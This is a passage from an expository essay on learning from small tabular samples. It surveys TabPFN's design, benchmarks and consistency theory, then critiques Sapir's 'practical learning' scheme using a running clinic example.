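To make an artificial table, a program picks a random size and a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the start of the diagram and passes them through small neural networks, decision trees and other functions, adding noise on the way. It then picks some points in the diagram as measurements and one as the answer. Some tables have missing values or distorted scales. The program hides some of the answers, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, learns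 to predict them from the rest of the table. Hollmann and colleagues repeated this for about 100 million tables, which took two weeks on eight graphics processors.

After that, the network's parameters stay fixed. The clinic gives the network the 30 records and a new patient's measurements, and it returns a probability of illness in one pass. This is called in-context learning because the network learns from the examples in its input.

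The coin example shows why the result approximates Bayesian prediction. Suppose we simulate millions of coins from the flat prior, toss each one six times, and train a network to predict the sixth toss from the first five. Among the coins with four heads in the first five tosses, 71% land heads on the sixth, so a network that minimises its average loss must learn to predict heads with 71% probability, without anyone programming the formula. Likewise, TabPFN's prior is the program that generates its training tables, and its designers change the prior by changing that program.

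### Benchmarks and size limits

Hollmann and colleagues tested the network on 29 real data sets that required predicting a category and 28 that required predicting a number, each with at most 10,000 rows and 500 measurements per row. They split every data set ten times into 90% for training and 10% for testing. Each rival method had up to four hours for tuning. The strongest rival was CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

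For predicting categories, the score was the chance that a method ranks a random member of a category above a random non-member, rescaled so that the best method on each data set gets 1 and the worst gets 0. TabPFN averaged 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752 with default settings, and 0.952 and 0.822 after tuning. For predicting numbers, TabPFN's advantage was smaller, at 0.968 to 0.875 after tuning. CatBoost still won on some data sets, and the rescaling enlarges small differences, so a comparison by sample size is more informative. On these data sets, TabPFN, with its learned prior, did as well with half the training examples as the next best method did with all of them.

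Later versions handle much larger tables.

| Model | Release | Rows | Measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 2022 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN v2 (*Nature*) | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

The limits for TabPFN-3 come from Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026), which also gives a limit of 20,000 measurements for tables of 1,000 rows. In November, TabPFN-3.5 was still the newest model in Prior Labs' *Changelog* (2026). Competitors include TabICLv2 and the model in *Mitra-v2 Technical Report* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists TabICLv2 with a limit of a million rows.

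According to Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the new model family ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. Its most accurate variant beats the best conventional method on 96% of the splits. On a harder benchmark, carefully tuned conventional networks still do better on very large tables and when the test data come from a later period or a new group, such as a hospital missing from the training data. On tables with up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches them for later periods and new groups.

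Results on medical data are more mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports scores of 0.901 for TabPFN-3 and 0.885 for XGBoost, another method based on decision trees, on a heart disease data set. Both scores vary by 0.03 or more between runs, so that data set alone doesn't show which method is better. TabPFN-3 also led on diabetes and breast cancer, but it trailed by about 0.03 on the intensive-care databases MIMIC and eICU, where scores varied much less. Another comparison, *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found what its title states. Most of this evidence comes from tables with hundreds or thousands of rows, so it may not apply to a clinic with 30 patients.

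### Whether such a network is consistent

TabPFN learns from the clinic's records without being trained on them, so it is not obvious that more records will keep helping. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) splits the network's error into variance, which comes from the chance selection of records, and bias, which remains after averaging over all possible samples. The variance vanishes as the number of records, n, grows, because each record has less influence. The bias can vanish for a wide range of distributions only if, in the limit, the prediction depends on just the records close to the new patient. Stone's condition that k/n tends to zero ensures this for nearest neighbours. A standard transformer gives more weight to similar records, but distant ones always keep some influence.

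Nagler checked this on 500 simulated data sets with five measurements and a wavy pattern of illness. The first TabPFN's variance fell in proportion to 1/n. Its bias fell until about n = 1,000, close to the size of the largest table in its training data, and then levelled off above zero. When Nagler gave the network only the records nearest to each new case, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher. The original network therefore does not appear to be consistent, though it was among the best methods available for tables of the size it was built for.

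More recent theory is more favourable, under certain conditions. *Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) links a network's ability to handle larger samples than it saw in training to its depth and to how it normalises its inputs. *Tabular Foundation Models for Weighted Regression and Classification* (2026) proves that a pretrained transformer can match the optimal rate n^(−2s/(2s+d)), apart from errors that shrink with a deeper network and more training tasks. This result requires the new task to be of a kind that the training tasks covered.

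Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, study networks that estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. They prove that, as samples grow, the estimates become as precise as theory allows in all but a vanishing share of populations. This requires a number of simulated data sets that grows roughly as the square of the prior's complexity. A guarantee for one fixed population, which consistency requires, may need a number that grows exponentially with that complexity. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a complexity of 20 would require 400 data sets for the first guarantee and could require nearly 500 million for the second.

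### A wrong prior that the sample is too small to expose

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka et al., 2026) separates three reasons why such a network may predict badly. Even an exact Bayesian calculation is uncertain after only n records, the network may fail to reproduce that calculation, and the prior may not match the real tasks. The paper compared networks with a slow but nearly exact calculation, on a prior simple enough to allow it, and found that the networks matched it very closely. The remaining errors tended to occur in situations that were rare in training, and averaging several separately trained networks reduced them. How much a mismatched prior worsens predictions on real data is still an open question.

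A small sample often cannot show that an assumption is wrong. Someone who expects nearly fair coins has no reason to reconsider after four heads in five tosses, since a fair coin gives at least four heads 19% of the time. If the coin lands heads 80% of the time, a standard test at the 5% level needs 18 tosses to have at least an 80% chance of showing that it is not fair.

For the checkerboard, we can calculate how wrong a prior can be and still be corrected by 30 records. Suppose the diagnoses follow the board, and every other pattern in the prior gives each diagnosis a 50% probability. Each record then doubles the odds in favour of the board, so seven records overcome prior odds of 100 to 1 against it, and 30 overcome odds of a billion to one. If a tenth of the diagnoses are wrong at random, 30 records typically raise the odds only about 60,000-fold. If the prior gives the board zero probability,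 no amount of data can raise it. Nagler restates a theorem that, under certain conditions, Bayesian prediction then converges to the closest approximation the prior contains.

A pretrained network may fail to make even the correction that the exact calculation would make. If checkerboards have a probability of one in a billion, 100 million training tables will probably not include any, so the network will not have been trained to recognise them. Similarly, TabPFN-2.5 did poorly on rapidly oscillating patterns. Prior Labs had to notice this gap before it could add better examples of such patterns to the synthetic tables. With those examples added, TabPFN-3 handles the patterns well.

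A broader prior also has drawbacks. According to *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026), learning can slow down as the prior becomes more diverse, because there are more possibilities to rule out. Even a broad prior's influence may not fade. Suppose sicker patients are more likely to receive a treatment, which makes the treatment look harmful. If most synthetic tables have little of this confounding, the network will tend to attribute the worse outcomes to the treatment. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) warns that the resulting bias may fade very slowly as data accumulate, or not at all.

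The clinic can still check the predictions on its own patients. It can leave out one patient at a time and have the network predict that patient's diagnosis from the other 29, which takes 30 quick passes and no retraining. Frequent mistakes would be a warning, although 30 results leave a wide margin of error. Conformal prediction can also produce valid prediction sets from the network's answers, whatever its prior, if the clinic sets aside enough patients for calibration. Neither method helps with patients unlike any in the records. If all 30 have high levels of a blood marker, the network will still return a probability for someone with a low level, and how it extends the pattern to that person depends on the synthetic tables.

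## Learning as the search for the least inconsistent hypothesis

Sapir's alternative to the statistical theory, called practical learning, makes the same smoothness assumption as nearest neighbours. It uses a training set, a set of hypotheses and the expectation that patients with similar measurements probably have similar diagnoses, but no distribution or growing sample. A learner should choose the hypothesis that violates this expectation least. The scheme seems to have no published responses, but its definitions are precise enough to test on examples.

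### Baseline cases and counterparts

A case is a set of measurements together with a diagnosis. The clinic's 30 records are observed cases. A hypothesis assigns a diagnosis to every possible reading, so it also produces cases, which Sapir calls hypothetical. If a hypothesis returns "ill" for a blood marker of 5, then "5, ill" is one of its hypothetical cases, whether or not any patient has had that reading.

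A practical learner scores each hypothesis in four steps:

1. It picks the cases to check, called baseline cases, which are either all observed or all hypothetical.
2. For each baseline case, it picks counterparts, which are cases of the other kind that ought to resemble it.
3. It measures how much each baseline case differs from its counterparts. This is the case inconsistency.
4. It combines these numbers into a total inconsistency, which must not fall when a case inconsistency rises.

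The learner returns the hypothesis with the lowest total.

Suppose five patients have blood markers of 3.5, 4.5, 4.7, 5.4 and 6.2. Those at 4.5 and 5.4 are ill, and the others are healthy. A new patient has a reading of 5. Sapir's version of k-nearest neighbours has only two hypotheses, that this patient is ill (1) or healthy (0). Each hypothesis has one hypothetical case, which is the baseline case, and the k closest records are that case's counterparts. The inconsistency is the difference between the hypothesis's value and the average diagnosis of those records.

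| k | Share of neighbours who are ill | Inconsistency of "ill" | Inconsistency of "healthy" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | healthy |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | ill |
| 5 | 2/5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | healthy |

This is the usual majority vote in new terms. The answer depends on k, which the scheme does not determine. The clinic cannot choose the k with the lowest inconsistency, because a single neighbour always agrees perfectly with one of the two answers, so no other k can have a lower inconsistency than k = 1.

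### Familiar learners in the same terms

Sapir describes other learners by changing the baseline cases, the counterparts and the way of measuring the difference.

| Learner | Baseline cases | Counterparts | Case inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | the records | the hypothesis's answer at the same readings | difference between the two answers |
| Nearest neighbours | the hypothesis's answer for the new patient | the k closest records | difference from their average |
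| Decision tree | the hypothesis's answer for the new patient | records that the tree's cuts leave in the same group | difference from their average |
| Linear support vector machine | the records | hypothetical cases with the same diagnosis, safely on the correct side | shortfall from the safe side |

The scheme's main merit is that it describes different learners in the same terms. In the table, for instance, nearest neighbours and decision trees differ only in which records they treat as similar. A clinic choosing between them can therefore ask whether overall distance or a few sharp cutoffs better identify similar patients.

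A support vector machine gives each patient a score f(x) and predicts "ill" if the score is positive. The diagnosis y is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. A record's inconsistency is 0 if y·f(x) is at least 1, and 1 − y·f(x) otherwise. The learner minimises the average inconsistency plus w‖b‖², where b is the list of weights that f gives to the measurements and w is a constant that the user chooses. According to *Understanding Machine Learning*, such a score can change by at most ‖b‖ per unit of distance, so adding w‖b‖² penalises steep scores.

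Sapir interprets this form of regularisation as the inconsistency of the hypothetical cases with each other, since a flatter score gives similar patients more similar values. This is an attractive explanation of why regularisation belongs in learning, but it is not part of the formal definition. That definition compares each baseline case only with counterparts of the other kind, so it never compares two hypothetical cases. Sapir can add the regularisation term only because the total may also depend on the hypothesis in other ways.

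Under this formula, every record on the wrong side adds at least 1. Suppose the score is the blood marker minus 5. An ill patient with a marker of 7 adds nothing, one with 5.5 adds 0.5, and one with 4.5, who is on the wrong side, adds 1.5. Sapir contradicts this in a comment on the support vector machine, writing that a record on the wrong side adds nothing if its score is between −1 and 1. That would be true of support vector regression, which predicts numbers and ignores errors below a chosen size, so Sapir may have confused the two.

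The slip does not affect the proof that the support vector machine fits the scheme, but it does affect Sapir's advice to use this learner when small errors are just measurement noise. The other half of the advice still holds. Records far on the wrong side of the boundary add the most, so a small sample with too many rare cases can distort it, and a clinic might then prefer a learner that ignores the largest errors.

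Sapir's version of naive Bayes, a classifier that treats each symptom as a separate piece of evidence, has a more serious error. For each symptom, Sapir finds the proportion of records with that symptom that disagree with the hypothesis, then multiplies these proportions. Suppose 10% of all patients are ill, as are 40% of those with symptom A and 40% of those with symptom B. For a patient with both symptoms, the product is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 for "ill" and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for "healthy". Sapir's learner chooses the hypothesis with the smaller product, so it answers "healthy".

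Naive Bayes answers "ill". Each symptom raises the odds of illness from 1:9 to 2:3, a factor of six, so both together raise them to 4:1, or 80%. The two methods are sure to agree only if ill and healthy patients are equally common. Sapir could repair the formula by adding a factor for how common each diagnosis is. But Sapir also claims that this learner needs no probabilistic justification, and the probabilistic version shows that this factor is missing.

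### Explanation instead of prediction

Since 2022 Sapir has called learning abduction, a term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, and has described a learner as searching for the best explanation of the records. *Toward Theory of Applied Learning* (Sapir, 2020) called it deduction. Sapir denies that learning is induction, because induction extends a known property from a sample to a population, whereas a learner first has to find the property. Sapir also denies that learning is a prediction problem, because nobody can score predictions about the future with the data available now.

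In Peirce's pattern for abduction, someone observes a surprising fact that would be a matter of course if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he mostly meant forming hypotheses, which deduction and induction then test, and his writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. In the clinic example, abduction in this sense would be forming the idea that the blood marker might have something to do with the disease. Choosing the best of the 872 ways a line can split the 30 patients comes later, and is closer to what philosophers now call inference to the best explanation.

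Other researchers in artificial intelligence have treated abduction and induction as separate kinds of inference. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) describes a cycle that uses abduction to turn raw observations into more useful training data, then uses induction to learn from that data.

Sapir accepts that applying the hypothesis to new patients takes an inductive step. The clinic wants a rule only to apply it to new patients, so the problem of induction remains, whatever we call the learning itself.

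The encyclopedia also discusses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection to Peirce that infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same facts. The clinic has the same problem, because infinitely many curves fit all 30 records. Sapir responds by preferring hypotheses that give similar answers for similar patients, so the scheme depends on smoothness whatever the inference is called.

### Percentiles, and a new learner for small samples

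The 2022 version of the scheme covers 14 learners according to the paper's abstract and 13 according to its conclusion. They include neural networks and two clustering methods, which group patients without using diagnoses. Clustering fits the scheme if the group number serves as the measurement and the patient's data as the answer.

This version also allows more ways to combine the deviations between records and hypothesis. The result must not depend on their order, and it must rise if all of them rise. The average meets these conditions, and Sapir proves that every percentile does too. With a percentile such as the median, a few outliers need not determine which hypothesis is chosen. Suppose rule A's predictions of length of stay are wrong by 1 day for four patients and by 100 days for a fifth, while rule B's are wrong by 10 days for all five. Rule B has the lower average error (10 days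 against 20.8), but rule A has the lower median error (1 day against 10).

Whether A is the better rule depends on whether the fifth patient's record is a mistake or a genuine long stay. The scheme gives no way to tell which it is, or to choose the percentile. For diagnoses, where each deviation is 0 or 1, percentiles are of little use. On 30 patients, a rule with no mistakes and a rule with 14 both have a median deviation of 0.

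Sapir also proposes a new version of nearest neighbours for small samples, which chooses k separately for each new patient. If a proportion p of the k closest records are ill, it computes

W = 2e^(−2k(p − ½)²),

and uses the k with the smallest W. The formula is Hoeffding's inequality, and Sapir treats W as an upper limit on the chance that the neighbours' majority is misleading. Suppose 12 of 30 patients are ill, including the five closest to the new patient. W is 0.16 for those five and about 1 for nearly the whole sample, so the learner uses a small neighbourhood and answers "ill", which seems sensible.

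The learner goes wrong when it has more data. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients are ill, including the 30 closest to the new patient. The other ill patients are spread evenly among the rest. W is about 6 × 10⁻⁷ for the closest 30 but 4 × 10⁻⁹ for nearly all the records, so the learner uses nearly all of them and answers "healthy". If 3% of patients belong to such a group, the learner will keep misdiagnosing them however many records it gets, because W measures how clear the majority is but not whether the people in it resemble the new patient.

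Sapir could fix this by limiting k to a share of the records that shrinks as n grows, which is Stone's condition for consistency. A limit theorem would then have improved a learner designed for finite samples. The learner also relies on a probability inequality, although the paper says it used no statistical concepts to formalise its criterion.

### A definition that every learner meets

Sapir calls ERM the most primitive practical learner. It only compares each record with the hypothesis's answer at the same readings. ERM over all possible predictors therefore qualifies too, and so does Memorize, which stores its records and gives a fixed answer to everyone else. If no two of the clinic's patients have the same readings, Memorize's total inconsistency is zero. So the scheme allows the same overfitting that Sapir criticizes in the statistical theory. The 2022 paper acknowledges that ERM and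 logistic regression tend to overfit because they ignore similarity between nearby cases.

The best reply is that Sapir's stated goal is low inconsistency over the records and the hypothetical cases together. Memorize does badly by that standard because its answer changes abruptly at each stored patient whose diagnosis differs from the fixed answer. But this goal is one of Sapir's informal assumptions, and the formal definition does not require it.

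Every learner meets the formal definition, even one that ignores its records and calls everyone healthy. To show this, we can score each hypothesis by its share of mistakes on the records, then add 2 to every score except that of "everyone is healthy". The total rises with each case inconsistency, as the definition requires, but "everyone is healthy" always has the lowest total. The same method works for any other classifier if we add 2 to the score of every hypothesis except the one it would return. The 2022 definition is no stricter, because it lets a learner consider only part of the hypothesis class, even a single hypothesis.

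Sapir's conjecture that every learning algorithm fits the scheme is therefore trivially true, and the worked examples cannot support it because any learner would fit. For logistic regression, for example, Sapir's formula averages the logarithm of each error, so a predictor that is within a trillionth of the truth on one record and almost completely wrong on the other 29 scores better than one that is off by 0.4 on all 30. The formula does not describe logistic regression, yet it fits the scheme just as the correct formula would.

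Sapir could give the conjecture content by requiring the extra term to measure how much the hypothesis's answers differ between nearby cases. The conjecture might then be false, but Sapir would probably welcome that, having doubted an earlier version in the 2020 paper and asked for a learner that works well but contradicts it. The learner that assumes a checkerboard is a candidate, because it needs only one record if the board is real but gives opposite answers on the two sides of every line.

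### How many records are enough

According to Sapir, practical learning makes it possible to ask whether a sample is sufficient. But it offers no criterion for sufficiency and no bound on the error. Low inconsistency cannot be the criterion, because it can occur by chance. If coin tosses decided the diagnoses, the three nearest neighbours would all have the same diagnosis 25% of the time, and that diagnosis would then have an inconsistency of zero.

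The statistical theory gives a required sample size, while practical learning has no comparable figure. Sapir calculated in 2020 that for a class with a VC dimension of 10, ERM needs 1,340,176 examples to come within 10 points of the best predictor with 95% confidence. Vapnik's bound gives only about 42,000. Either may be far more than a clinic can collect.

A defender could reply that sufficiency need not involve a distribution. Sapir suggests comparing learners by their robustness to the peculiarities of small samples. The clinic can measure one kind of robustness by leaving out one record at a time. In the example with five patients and k = 3, removing either of the two ill neighbours changes the answer from "ill" to "healthy". An answer that depends on a single record gives the clinic a reason to collect more records.

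Stability of this kind also appears in the statistical theory. Sapir takes a definition of the prediction problem from a 2006 article by Sayan Mukherjee and colleagues. Its main result is that a form of stability is sufficient for generalisation, but the proof assumes i.i.d. examples. Without an assumption that connects the records to future patients, stability implies little about error, since a learner that labels every patient healthy is perfectly stable.

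### Testing on new patients

Sapir says that textbooks usually don't discuss testing a rule on new data. But *Understanding Machine Learning*, which Sapir cites, has a chapter on validation. Ji's lecture slides, *Model Selection and Validation*, quote a theorem from the book that applies Hoeffding's inequality to held-out examples.

A course at the Czech Technical University also teaches students to train on one part of the data, select a model on another and test only at the end. Its slides describe structural risk minimisation with VC bounds as "Beautiful theory but not used in practice". That remark supports Sapir's broader complaint that practitioners do not use much of the theory, but the course also shows that courses on the theory do teach testing.

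Sapir has a better point about the place of testing in the whole process. In the 2020 paper, learning is one stage of a cycle that starts with an idea about what might predict the disease and ends with a test on new patients. If the rule fails, the clinic returns to an earlier stage. In Sapir's example, a clinic hopes for at most 10% errors and finds 50% among 50 new patients. Sapir uses Hoeffding's inequality to put the chance that the rule is still satisfactory at 2 × 10⁻⁷. (Strictly, this limits the chance of such a bad result if the rule's true error were 10%.)

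So Sapir relies on a finite-sample guarantee from statistics when testing the hypothesis on new patients. That guarantee is about all the test samples the clinic might have drawn, and Sapir elsewhere dismisses claims about such samples as speculation. The cycle also needs either fresh patients for each test or an allowance for the number of attempts.

### What would make it a theory of small samples

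To be a theory of small samples, practical learning would need a result that connects inconsistency on the records to error on a new patient. One such result requires no distribution. Suppose the clinic predicts lengths of stay. Assume that the typical stay changes by at most c days per unit of the blood marker, and that every recorded stay is within e days of the typical stay for its reading. Then the average stay of the k nearest neighbours differs from the new patient's typical stay by at most

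c·r + e,

where r is the neighbours' average distance from the new patient. With c = 2, e = 1 and neighbours at distances of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the limit is 1.8 days. It applies to the sample in hand, with no reference to samples the clinic did not draw. It also gives a criterion for sufficiency, because a clinic that needs to be within 2 days has enough records for this patient, while one that needs to be within 1 day does not.

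The term e does not shrink when the clinic averages more neighbours, because all the recorded stays might be too long. Sapir recommends averaging to smooth out uncertain measurements, but this helps only if errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, which is an assumption about probability. Sapir assumes only that similar patients are *likely* to have similar answers. A single stay of 105 days would break the bound unless e were very large. Once the theory allows exceptions, it needs to specify how common they are and whether the records might contain a disproportionate number of them.

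This does not require an infinite population, which Sapir considers unrealistic. If the clinic draws 30 records at random from a list of 1,000 patients, Hoeffding's inequality holds for the whole list, and the only randomness comes from the clinic's draw. A clinic that takes the first 30 patients to arrive would still have to assume that they resemble the rest.
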